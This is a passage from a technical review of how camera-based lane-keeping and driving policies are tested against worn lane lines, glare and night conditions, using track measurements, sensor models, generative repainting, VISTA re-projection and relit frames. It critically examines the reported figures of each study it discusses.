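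The result does not show that wear is harmless, because most lines were already good enough for most of these cars before repainting. One car recorded no failures on several sites, so new paint could not improve its results there. Some failures also had causes unrelated to paint quality, such as a change from a double yellow line to a dashed white one.

### Worn lines combined with glare

On a test track, den Otter could keep the road the same and change only the line and the light. Three production cars drove along each of the four lines at about 80 km/h, on a dry surface one day and a wet surface the next. Cameras filmed the dashboard symbols in 414 valid runs. A run counted as a full detection if the car detected the line throughout.

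| Condition | Runs with full detection |
|---|---|
| Day, driving away from the sun | 93% |
| Day, driving towards a low sun | 70% |
| Night, no other lights | 100% |
| Night, oncoming dipped headlights | 65% |
| Night, oncoming main-beam headlights | 43% |

In complete darkness, all three cars detected every line in all 87 runs, including the old paint, even when it was wet and had a retroreflectivity of only 18, far below the Croatian threshold of 54.5. The minimum value therefore depends on the camera and the conditions, so it isn't suitable as a fixed point at which simulated cars stop detecting the line.

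Across all conditions, the cars fully detected the old line in 61% of runs and the new lines in 73% to 82%. They had no recorded failures in complete darkness, so the entire difference arose in daylight or against oncoming headlights. A simulated test of worn paint on a dark road with no oncoming traffic could easily find no failures, while the same paint combined with glare would cause many. The simulation therefore needs to model both the paint and the scattering of light in the lens accurately.

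Detection varied at least as much between cars as between lines. One car achieved full detection in 58% of its runs and another in 84%. The oncoming cars were parked for safety, so their headlights shone into the camera for longer than those of passing traffic would. The percentages are useful for comparing lines and lighting, but they don't estimate how often a car loses the line on an ordinary journey.

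### Simulating detections instead of images

This suggests that testers could simulate fading by modelling the lane detector's output, leaving the image unaltered or rendering none. For a line of a given quality, the program randomly selects whether the camera detects it, how far ahead, and with what error in position. The controller then steers by these imperfect lines. Engineers call this a phenomenological sensor model because it reproduces the sensor's observed behaviour without calculating how the light produced it.

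A first version of the model can use the Croatian figures. Lines with a retroreflectivity of at least 54.5 had weak or no detection in 9% of the 50-metre intervals, and the model can treat the line as lost in those intervals. The simplest program removes the line from each interval with a probability of 9%, independently of earlier intervals. A loss then lasts 1.1 intervals on average, or 55 metres.

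Real losses may last longer, because a worn patch or a wet surface can continue for hundreds of metres. A better model uses separate chances, per interval, of losing a detected line and of recovering a lost one. If the chance of recovery is 25%, an average loss lasts four intervals, or 200 metres. Setting the chance of loss at about 2.5% keeps the share of lost intervals at 9%.

Suppose that the car's direction is wrong by 0.3° whenever it has no line to follow, and that it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side:

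| | Independent losses | Clustered losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intervals lost | 9% | 9% |
| Average length of a loss | 55 m | 200 m |
| Sideways movement during an average loss | 0.29 m | 1.05 m |
| Car stays in its lane during an average loss | yes | no |

Both versions match the same detection rate, but only one predicts that the car will leave its lane. A detection rate alone is therefore not enough data for this kind of model. The tester also needs the length of each detection loss, which an average over a whole road does not provide.

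Position errors need the same care. Like image noise, independent errors partly cancel between frames, so averaging 30 frames reduces a 10-centimetre error to about 2 centimetres. But if worn paint on one edge of the line shifts every measurement 10 centimetres to the same side, the car follows the shifted line. The model should also sometimes return the wrong line, because a detector that misses a faint line may detect a crack or the next lane's marking instead.

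This method needs no rendering, so a tester can quickly simulate thousands of kilometres with different controllers, speeds and road curvatures. It can also use a road authority's retroreflectivity measurements, which would let an engineer estimate where worn lines are most likely to cause trouble.

But the model can only reproduce failures that someone has already measured, and the measurements apply to a particular camera and its software. Data from the best car on den Otter's track would make the worst one look much safer than it was. The method also requires a system that passes lane lines to a separate controller, so it cannot test an end-to-end policy such as DAVE-2.

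Editing the paint texture tests the actual network and can expose unexpected failures, such as a detector that follows the edge of a flaked patch. It works with any camera-based policy, but each run takes more computing time, and the night results depend on whether the simulator reproduces the paint's glass beads, the lens and the camera's exposure. A tester can combine the methods by running the real detector on a limited set of edited scenes, recording how often, how long and how far it goes wrong, and using those figures in the faster model. Any error in the rendered paint then affects every simulated kilometre, so the edited scenes first need to be checked against real lines with measured Qd and retroreflectivity.

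## Night and weather produced by generative models

A physical simulation of night requires measurements of paint, lamps and lenses. A generative model learns what night looks like from large numbers of photographs, and can then repaint a daytime frame as night. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) connected such models to a driving simulator. The simulator still calculated the car's motion, but the driving system received repainted camera frames.

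The researchers used diffusion models. In training, a program adds more and more noise to an image, and the network learns to reverse the process. To produce a new image, the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps (30 in this study), guided by a text prompt.

### What each method keeps of the road

The study compared three ways of altering a frame. One of them, instruction editing, takes the whole frame and a command such as "change season to autumn". Two settings control how much weight the model gives to the frame and to the command. The model may redraw the road if the command has too much weight, and it hardly changes the season if the frame does.

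Inpainting uses a simulator-generated mask that marks every road pixel. The model repaints everything outside the mask and leaves the road and its markings unchanged.

Inpainting with refinement adds another step to make the road match its new surroundings. The program partly covers the inpainted image with noise, and a second diffusion model removes the noise. Removing it can change the road, so a map of the edges in the original frame guides the model.

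Inpainting is poorly suited to testing night vision because it can darken the sky and the verges, but the road stays as bright as in the original daytime frame and the distant lane lines keep their contrast. The researchers argue that a well-trained lane-keeping system should rely on the road and ignore the background, and inpainting tests whether it does. If the system fails on such a frame, the unfamiliar surroundings have probably confused it. The failure does not show that it cannot find lane lines in the dark.

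### Rejecting images in which the road has changed

A repainted frame is a valid perturbation only if the correct steering stays the same. To check this, the program uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and repainted frames. It then scores the similarity of the two masks from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), discards any image that scores below 0.9 and generates another. It rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and less than 1% of the inpainted ones.

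The researchers then showed people 108 pairs of original and repainted frames, half of which the program had accepted. They asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on the answer for 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Program rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

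The paper reports that the program wrongly accepted 3% of images (3 of 87 pairs). But those 3 are 6% of the 51 images the program accepted, and 13% of the 23 in which people saw an altered road. The table also leaves out the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which probably include the hardest cases.

In a second survey, people rated the realism of single images on a five-point scale. All the repainted images had passed the check. Refined images scored slightly higher than inpainted ones, and instruction-edited images scored lowest.

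### A faster network for closed-loop driving

Diffusion models are too slow to repaint every frame of a normal closed-loop test. The table shows the time per image and how long a test run of 2,000 simulation steps takes with DAVE-2.

| Method | Time per image | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| No repainting | – | 15.7 min |
| Instruction editing | 895 ms | 76.9 min |
| Inpainting | 1,245 ms | 53.2 min |
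| Inpainting with refinement | 2,173 ms | 74.1 min |
| CycleGAN | 12 ms | 16.0 min |

Instruction editing was the fastest diffusion method per image but had the longest runs, because the program rejected and replaced so many of its images.

The researchers could pause the simulator while a diffusion model ran, so the delay alone did not rule these models out. But a diffusion model can also repaint two successive frames very differently, so a tree in one frame may be a house in the next.

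Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion images to train 27 CycleGANs, one for each combination of nine conditions and three diffusion methods. The 2025 filter benchmark excluded CycleGAN because of its narrow range, but that matters less here because each CycleGAN handles one simulator and one condition. Each contains one network that turns a plain frame into, for example, a night frame, and another that turns it back. Training penalises differences between the original frame and the reconstructed one, which encourages the networks to preserve the content of the scene.

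A CycleGAN treats similar frames similarly, which reduces flicker but can also make its mistakes persist. If it draws the edge of the road too far left at the start of a bend, it will probably do so throughout the bend. It also redraws every pixel, so even a CycleGAN trained on inpainted images does not copy the road exactly. The program checks the CycleGAN's frames during the drive, but the people in the surveys judged only images from the diffusion models.

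### Failures in the repainted simulator

The researchers tested four lane-keeping systems in the Udacity simulator, three of them convolutional networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) and one a vision transformer. They chose nine conditions and sorted them into three groups by how much the images differed from the systems' training images. They left out rain and snow because a slippery road can require different steering. A failure meant the car left its lane or hit an obstacle. The table adds up the failures of all four systems.

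| Conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, summer, afternoon | 35 | 12 | 22 |
| Autumn, desert, winter | 124 | 24 | 20 |
| Dust storm, forest, night | 252 | 61 | 50 |
| All nine | 411 | 97 | 92 |

The 108 runs produced 600 failures. The paper groups night with dust storm and forest, and does not report how many of the 363 failures in that group happened at night.

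The same four systems failed 31 times in the simulator's own range of weather and times of day. The researchers call the difference a twentyfold increase, but they do not state how many runs produced the 31 failures, so the two totals may not be comparable.

The locations of the failures are better evidence that repainting exposed new ones. The researchers divided the track into 40 sectors. Epoch failed in four sectors in the simulator's own conditions and in 35 with instruction-edited images of a dust storm, forest and night. At least 31 of those 35 had shown no failure before. With refined images of the same three conditions, it failed in only six sectors, so as few as two may have been new.

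The researchers also ran a preliminary test in CARLA with InterFuser, a system that combines three cameras with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. InterFuser committed no infractions in the ordinary simulator, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles when given repainted camera images.

### Whether the generator caused the failures

A generative model may move a lane line or add one, and a car that follows the altered line has not made a mistake. Baresi and colleagues say their check removes images in which the road has changed, and that they set its threshold high to keep bad images out, even if it also removes good ones.

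*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) evaluates networks that make simulated frames look real. One of its checks compares road masks from the original and generated frames. For lane keeping, the masks include the central and outer lane lines as part of the road, so the check compares the road's outline but not the markings inside it. A generator could therefore move the centre line by half a metre, or erase it, and the two masks could still match.

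The threshold also allows the whole road to shift a little. If the score is the intersection over union of the two masks, a road 7 metres wide can move 0.37 metres sideways and still score 0.9. A car that perfectly followed the repainted road would drive 0.37 metres off centre in the simulator.

Lambertenghi and Stocco compared the score with the steering errors of DAVE-2 on translated images. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.44, depending on the generator, so the score accounted for only 10% to 19% of the variation in error. In most cases the score still correlated with error more strongly than the other single-image measures they calculated.

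The results in Udacity strengthen the objection. Instruction editing had the highest rejection rate and the lowest realism score, and it produced 69% of the failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that its less realistic images may mislead the driving systems. They add that these images differ most from the training data, which would make them harder to handle even if the road were drawn correctly. The 189 failures from the other two methods are more credible, although a CycleGAN redrew the lane lines in those runs too.

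In CARLA, the check also covers vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. It compares the position and shape of a traffic light but not its colour. If the CycleGAN dulled a red lamp until it looked unlit, the frame could still pass the check, and the test would record a red-light infraction. This might explain some of the 25 infractions.

When the researchers retrained the four systems on a mixture of original and generated images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog. The generated images apparently taught the systems something useful about the simulator's weather, even though the simulator renders it independently. But the researchers report no comparison with systems that received the same extra training on the original images alone.

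A separate test can show whether a generated simulation causes failures by itself. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses a world model, which generates the next camera frames from earlier ones and the car's motion. When the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path, it completed all 90 test events, so none of them was impossible to complete. The test does not show whether the generated images are misleading, because a car following a recorded path ignores the camera. A stronger control would have a person steer using only the generated frames.

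### Comparing a planner's response to real and generated video

Another way to test realism is to compare how a driving policy responds to real and generated video of the same scene. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, did this at Waymo and Google DeepMind with an end-to-end planner. Their video generator receives the road map, the positions of other road users, the weather and the angle of the sun. For each scene, the planner proposed ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. The test then had four steps:

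1. Match each path to the nearest one in the other set, and average the distances.
2. Mix the 20 paths and divide them at random into two new sets of ten.
3. Repeat the random division 1,000 times, measuring the distance each time.
4. Fail the scene if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a larger distance than the original sets.

Even a perfect generator would pass only about 95% of scenes, because the rest would fail by chance. The table also shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over five seconds.

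| Video | Scenes passed | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.755 |
| Generated, original conditions | 69.6% | 0.859 |
| Generated, rain | 69.3% | 0.874 |
| Generated, night | 67.7% | 0.876 |

Replacing real video with generated video of the same conditions increased the planner's error by 0.105. Changing the generated video from noon to midnight increased it by 0.011, about a tenth as much.

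The test compares the generated night with the original recording, even if the recording shows daytime. A night that is far too bright might pass more often than an accurate one, because it would change the planner's response less. The pass rate of 67.7% therefore does not measure how realistic the generated night is.

The videos are also only 128 × 128 pixels. If the camera has a 50° field of view, one pixel covers about 20 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres, which is wider than a typical 15-centimetre lane line. The tests were open-loop.

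Training on the generated videos helped the planner on real nights. Its average error between 22:00 and 04:00 was 0.733 after further training on real video alone, and 0.710 after training on a combination of generated and real video.

### World models fast enough for driving tests

Newer world models generate video fast enough for closed-loop tests. Waymo (2026) has demonstrated one that changes the time of day and weather on request, but the announcement includes no test of realism or driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) provides more evidence. Its single-camera version generates 68 frames per second on one graphics processor. A text prompt sets the weather and lighting, while the simulator supplies a drawing of the lane lines and road users for every frame. The drawing constrains which lanes the model can generate more tightly than a text prompt alone would.

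The researchers ran a lane detector on the generated frames, and its output matched the map with an F1 score of 0.828. They do not report the detector's score on the corresponding real videos, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the generator.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* tested four driving policies in closed loop on 501 scenes. The policies ranked the same for collisions and road departures as they did in NuRec, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real recordings. Three of the four were the same model with different numbers of cameras, so the ranking was fairly easy to reproduce. NuRec shows each scene in its recorded lighting, so the agreement supports using OmniDreams in recorded conditions but does not test a night created by a text prompt.

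A lane detector's score cannot measure how realistic generated night images are, because a generator that kept distant lines unnaturally clear would score higher than one that darkened them correctly.

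## From day to night in a simulator built from real recordings

The accuracy of a night scene created by a generative model is hard to check. A real night recording avoids this problem, but on its own it allows only open-loop tests. The VISTA simulator allows closed-loop tests by changing the viewpoint of recorded frames when a policy leaves the human driver's path. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used VISTA to measure how much performance daytime-trained policies lose at night, and how that loss compares with the effects of a new season, rain or city streets.

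### Driving through a recording

Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, introduced VISTA. The simulator repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the virtual car's new position. At speed *v* and curvature κ, its heading changes by *v* × Δ*t* × κ during a time step Δ*t*.
2. Find the recorded frame taken nearest to that position.
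3. Estimate how far away each pixel's surface is, and place the pixels as points in three-dimensional space.
4. Project those points into a camera at the virtual car's position.

A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *f* × *X*/*Z* pixels from the image centre, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 500 and a lane line lies 1.5 metres to the right. Ten metres ahead, the line appears 75 pixels from the centre. If the virtual car moves half a metre to the right, the line shifts to 50 pixels. If the program wrongly estimates the distance as 12 metres, it places the line at 54 pixels, as if the line were 8 centimetres further from the car.

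The 2020 version could move the viewpoint by up to 1.5 metres and rotate it by up to 15°. The original camera had a wide view, so the program could crop the image after shifting it and fill small gaps from neighbouring pixels.

### Real darkness, with headlights that do not turn

VISTA's night images come from drives at night, because re-projection changes the viewpoint but not the lighting. The images therefore contain real sensor noise, automatic exposure and headlight beams that weaken with distance. The three hours of recordings described in *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) include day and night. In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) used almost the same test conditions as Mallak and Maalouf, with about two hours of driving recorded at different times of day.

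Re-projection introduces one error that matters mainly at night. A real car's headlights turn with the car, but in VISTA the lit patch of road stays where the recording car's headlights left it, so it still follows the human driver's path when the virtual car turns away. This would make the task unrealistically easy for a policy that steers towards the brightest asphalt.

Another simulator error may make night driving harder. When the virtual car strays far from the lane centre, parts of the image have no recorded content and stay black. Wang and colleagues found that their policy used these black areas as a cue for returning to the lane. Real darkness could mislead a policy that learned this cue from daytime recordings, and the simulator would then cause part of its drop in performance at night.

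The simulator can add computer models of other road users to the recording. In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) light these models with the scene's average colour and a lamp infinitely far behind the camera, so a car 50 metres ahead is lit as strongly as one at 10 metres. Light from a small lamp would be 25 times weaker at 50 metres.

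### Five factors and up to three changes

Mallak and Maalouf describe each condition by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained most policies on rural roads in summer, in dry weather, by day and with other cars. They then tested each policy in its training condition and in conditions that differed by one, two or three factors. For most policies, then, a summer night on a rural road counts as one change, and a summer night in the city counts as two.

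The table shows average losses from single changes, relative to each policy's success in its training condition.

| Single change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% |

The rain figure may not be comparable with the others. The listed conditions include rain only in the city, so a policy must have trained in the city for rain to be the only change. The one such policy in the results uses features from a large pretrained model and scored 93.1% in rain, which matches the reported loss. The losses for night and city streets also include results from much weaker policies.

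The average for night also hides large differences between policies. The best one in the study scored 92.1% on rural roads at night, down from 100% by day. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, give results for a convolutional network trained from scratch, which fell from 100% to 30%. (Their night test also used car models that were absent from training.)

### Why the losses do not add up

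Night and city streets together caused an average loss of 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. If the two effects had added up, the loss would have been about 62%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make some of the edges visible again.

The scores of their best policy cast doubt on this explanation:

| Scene and road users | Day, dry | Night, dry | Day, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
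| Rural, cars | 100.0% | 92.1% | not tested |
| Rural, animals | 97.3% | 86.2% | not tested |
| Urban, cars | 60.6% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Urban, animals | 63.6% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

Success was 8 to 11 points lower at night on rural roads but more than 22 points higher at night in the city. City success was also about 20 points higher in rain, which street lamps cannot explain. The dry daytime recordings of the city were probably harder for some other reason, such as sharper bends, heavier traffic or strong shadows. The comparison between day and night therefore reflects differences between drives as well as in light.

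Combining night with a change of season had the opposite effect. The loss was 81.0% from a spring day to a summer night and 68.8% from an autumn day to a summer night. Both losses are far larger than one would expect from the averages for night and for most season changes.

Such an interaction can arise when a policy relies on more than one cue. Suppose it can follow either the colour of the verge or the texture of the asphalt. If only summer growth changes the verge or only darkness hides the texture, the policy can still use the other cue. When both happen at once it has neither, so the combined loss is much greater than the sum of the losses from each change alone. If two changes damage the same cue, the second does little further harm.

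This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Every night condition in the results table is in summer, so a policy trained in spring never encountered night without a change of season. The policies trained in spring and autumn were also small, had no pretrained features, and learned from only five recordings and one recording, respectively. The 81.0% therefore reflects a weaker group of policies than the 31.0% for night alone. Measuring the interaction would require testing the same policy on a spring night, a summer day and a summer night.

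Averages by number of changes are misleading for the same reason. The best policy scored 89.0% with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three, but the third change did not make driving easier. The average for one change includes the difficult urban day, while the average for three changes covers only three conditions, including a snowy rural day on which the policy scored 98.7%.

### Pretrained features and the time they take

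Mallak and Maalouf compared three small networks trained from scratch. The fully connected network processes the image as a list of pixels, the convolutional one detects local patterns, and the transformer divides the image into patches and compares them with one another.

Other policies used features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large models already trained on general image or image-text datasets. The researchers kept these models unchanged and trained only a small transformer to turn their features into driving commands.

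| Policy | Mean success in changed conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 36.9% | not stated |
| Convolutional | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

Pretrained features give a large advantage. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found in *FROST-Drive* that driving policies generalised better when the pretrained image network stayed unchanged, though their finding is not specific to night.

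The transformer's advantage over the convolutional network is less certain. Mallak and colleagues report that transformers and convolutional networks trained from scratch performed similarly. Their convolutional network averaged 55% across almost the same changed conditions, close to the transformer's 57.2% in the later study. Differences in training may therefore account for much of the 17-point gap.

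BLIP-2 is slow because the policy needs separate features for each image patch, so the program repeats part of the calculation for each of the 256 patches. Each time, it adds a large negative number to the attention scores of distant patches, which nearly removes their influence. This step alone takes 2.17 seconds.

A car at 50 km/h travels almost 33 metres in 2.355 seconds. The simulator advances only after receiving a command, so this delay does not affect the policy's results. DINO features achieved nearly the same success in about a sixtieth of the time, so the benefit at night does not require a model that is too slow to drive.

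Mallak and colleagues sped up BLIP-2 by randomly leaving out half of the patches in every frame. This halved the time for the slow step to 1.11 seconds. It also raised the success rate at night from 89% to 92% on rural roads and from 78% to 87% in the city. They argue that neighbouring patches contain much the same information, and that a policy trained on random subsets is less likely to depend on accidental patterns.

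### Frame histories that did not help

Using several frames had mixed results in Mallak and Maalouf's tests, though in principle it should help in the dark, since averaging reduces random noise once the program has aligned the images to allow for the car's movement. They gave two policies 16 frames covering about a second. The transformer's mean success fell from 57.2% with a single frame to 49.2% with 16. A convolutional network with a memory reached 47.0%, which was better than the ordinary convolutional network's 40.4% but still below the single-frame transformer.

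These policies scored only 61% and 59% even in their own training condition, where the single-frame transformer scored 100%. The result therefore shows a problem with how they learned to drive and gives little evidence about whether a well-trained policy would benefit from earlier frames at night.

One possible cause is that movement between frames reveals how the car is already steering, so a policy can learn to continue that steering regardless of the road. Amini and colleagues found this problem with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. They added training examples in which the car had just made a random movement, so that its motion no longer revealed the correct command. On a real test track, this reduced the average number of interventions by the safety driver from 18 to 6.5.

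### Training on other seasons, on night and on more recordings

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the small transformer on five recordings from other seasons. Mean success was 52.4% after training in summer, 50.9% after snowy winter and 45.4% after spring. They recommend winter training when only one factor is likely to change, because the winter policy scored 98% after one change. But the only listed condition that differs from a snowy rural day by one factor replaces cars with animals, so the 98% doesn't measure how well winter training prepares a policy for night.

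The paper also reports that going from 5 to 14 recordings raised mean success by 11.8 points, but this compares five spring recordings with 14 summer ones. With only summer recordings, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. One autumn recording produced 51.5%, so the choice of recording mattered at least as much as the number.

Adding rural night recordings to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success rate in the city from 84.8% to 89.2% at night and from 60.6% to 70.1% by day, but lowered it from 86.2% to 80.8% on rural roads at night with animals. The large daytime gain suggests that the extra recordings helped by adding variety as well as by exposing the policy to darkness. When the researchers also added urban daytime recordings, success on rural roads at night with animals recovered to 85.7%.

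### What counts as success

Each test episode lasts 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds. It ends early if the car collides, leaves its lane or road, or becomes unstable. The researchers measure the share of the 200 steps completed and the share of episodes completed in full. A car that leaves the road after six seconds still scores 90% on the first measure.

Even the best score, 92.1%, is far from safe driving. Whichever measure applies, at least 8 of 100 episodes ended early. That is more than 40 failures an hour, based on about 11 minutes of driving. The episodes include other road users to avoid, so the rate on an ordinary road would probably be lower.

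Short episodes can also miss slow drift, which faint lane lines might cause at night. At 30 km/h, a steady half-degree error in direction moves the car 0.49 metres sideways in 6.7 seconds, so a well-centred car would usually stay in its lane. In 20 seconds, roughly the length of Mallak and colleagues' episodes, the car would move 1.45 metres and fail.

The study also provides only limited evidence about current systems, because its policies are small and were trained on very little driving, just 14 recordings. Large released policies need to be tested separately under altered lighting.

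### How much of the loss comes from low light

A policy can fail at night because the images contain too little information, or because it has never learned to use such images. The results suggest that the second cause accounts for most of the drop in performance. On rural roads at night, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded far more often than the convolutional network trained from scratch, so the images must contain much of the information needed to steer.

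Policies trained on night recordings also drove well at night. In *VISTA 2.0*, a camera policy that learned from a controller with access to the car's exact position crashed in 0.2% of daytime runs and no night runs. A policy trained to imitate human steering crashed in 8% of daytime runs and 0.8% of night runs. A run counted as a crash if the car strayed more than two metres from the human driver's path, which is a lenient limit.

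In the 2020 study, Amini and colleagues found that policies took longer to learn from night recordings, where lane markings and other cues were often hard to see. Rain made little difference, even with drops on the lens.

The label "night" also covers very different amounts of light. Wang and colleagues describe the rural nights in *Drive Anywhere* as extremely dark, while city streets usually have lamps. When the researchers replaced the features of dark or tree-covered patches in their training data with those of other objects, success at night rose by 11% to 13% in the city but fell by 2% to 5% on rural roads. None of these studies measured the light in lux, so they can't show how dark a road must be before a policy starts to fail.

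There is little evidence from real cars in low light. Mallak and colleagues' policy had never trained in an underground car park, but it drove through a dim one and avoided cones and boxes. They do not report the number of runs or compare the results with driving in the same car park under bright light. Isolating the effect of darkness would require repeated drives along one route from afternoon to midnight, or copies of the same frames that differ only in their lighting.

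## Real frames relit as night

Comparing copies of the same frame that differ only in lighting rules out the effects of differences between drives. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving policies on such copies in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They also made a version of each frame without a nearby pedestrian, to compare the effect of lighting with that of something a driver must react to.

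Three of the policies, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, are end-to-end planners that build a view of the road from above. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front camera and the car's own motion, while DiffusionDriveV2 also uses lidar. The other three, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, are vision-language-action models.

### Two edits of each frame

The main set of frames, 88 from Boston and 148 from Singapore, comes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. These frames typically show a pedestrian 5 to 15 metres ahead. A second set has 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded driving.

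To remove a pedestrian, one network outlines the person and another fills the gap with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, the program also deletes the pedestrian's lidar points. The filling leaves traces, so the researchers pasted similar patches onto empty road as a control. The patches moved the plans 5% to 17% as far as removing a pedestrian did.

The night-style filter changes every pixel in four steps:

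1. Reduce the colour saturation to 0.45 of its original strength.
2. Raise the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.2 (the gamma).
3. Multiply it by a gain of 0.45 and by a blue tint.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 7/255, then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

This type of filter is not unusual. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) uses the same gamma, with moderate noise, to represent city streets at night.

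### Why the lane lines stand out more

Paint and asphalt are nearly grey, so the change in saturation hardly affects them. Without the tint and noise, the filter has this effect:

| | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Lane paint | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Road | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Difference between paint and road | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Ratio of paint to road | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Dark coat | 0.15 | 0.007 |

The filter halves the difference between paint and road but more than triples their ratio, so lane lines become relatively more distinct. Wear and haze, by contrast, lower the ratio. Noise does little to hide the line, because the remaining difference is about nine times the noise in a single pixel.

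The filter makes lane lines easier to pick out but pedestrians in dark clothes harder to see. It shrinks the difference between a dark coat and the road from 0.15 to 0.025, slightly less than the noise, though a network can still find the person by combining many pixels.

Dimming every lamp equally would instead multiply all pixel values by the same factor, if the camera's tone curve is a simple power law. The paint-to-road brightness ratio would stay at 2.7, so with the paint at 0.28 the road would be at 0.10 instead of 0.03. *DarkQA* (2025), a benchmark of dim indoor scenes, uses this more physical approach. It reduces the light and adds noise in the linear sensor values, then applies the camera's processing and checks the result against real pairs of bright and dark photographs.

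Headlights can also raise the ratio of paint brightness to road brightness, but the amount depends on the paint's retroreflectivity, which a daytime image does not show.

### How far the plans moved

Each plan covers the next 2.5 seconds in 0.1-second steps. Yang and colleagues measured the difference between two plans as the average distance between matching points. *F* is the difference between the plans with and without the pedestrian, and *I* is the difference between the plans for the original and relit frames. They divided the average *F* by the average *I*. A ratio above 1 means the pedestrian changed the plan more, on average, than the lighting did.

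The distance between two plans reflects differences in speed as well as direction. If one plan has the car driving at 8 metres per second and the other follows the same line 10% slower or faster, the average distance between them is 1 metre.

| Policy | Ratio *F*/*I* | Planned speed after relighting | Clearance after relighting | Planned distance, original frame (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
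| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m | 0.50 |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m | 0.79 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 (with lidar) | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m | 0.88 |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m | 2.19 |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m | 1.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m | 1.13 |

Removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the filter did. Three policies planned to drive faster in the relit frames, and their distance from the pedestrian, averaged along the plan, fell by 0.24 to 0.47 metres. DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive more slowly and stay further away.

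The researchers used an independent object detector to check that the pedestrian remained visible. It detected a pedestrian in all of the original frames, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed, and in 89.9% of the relit ones. The filter may therefore have hidden the pedestrian in about a tenth of the relit frames. When the researchers kept only the edits that the detector had confirmed, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1 for every policy.

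This comparison also shows that failure to see the pedestrian cannot explain most of the effect. If the filter had only hidden the pedestrian, the relit plan would match the plan without the pedestrian, and the ratio would be 1. The filter moved the plans two to four times as far, so the policies must also have reacted to something else, possibly the darkness, the tint, the noise or the unfamiliar look of the whole image. The experiment cannot separate these because the researchers applied all four steps together at one strength.

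### What a low ratio means

A ratio can be low because lighting has a large effect or because the pedestrian has a small one, and here the pedestrian's effect was very small. In nuScenes frames where the car needed to react, seeing the pedestrian improved the plans' safety by 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Substituting the human driver's path gave 0.57.

The ratio also does not show the absolute size of the shifts. For frames in which the pedestrian required no reaction, Yang and colleagues converted *F* into a steadiness score, which they call specificity. Converting the scores back gives a shift of about 9 centimetres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 41 centimetres for SimLingo. Dividing these by the ratios suggests that the filter moved the two plans by roughly 0.35 and 1.8 metres. These estimates are rough because the ratios also include other frames, but they show how two policies with nearly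 equal ratios can differ about fivefold in how far the lighting moves their plans.

A weaker filter would probably have produced smaller shifts and higher ratios. The finding that lighting has a larger effect than the pedestrian therefore applies to this filter at this strength. Testing a range of strengths would show how much darkening brings the ratio below 1.

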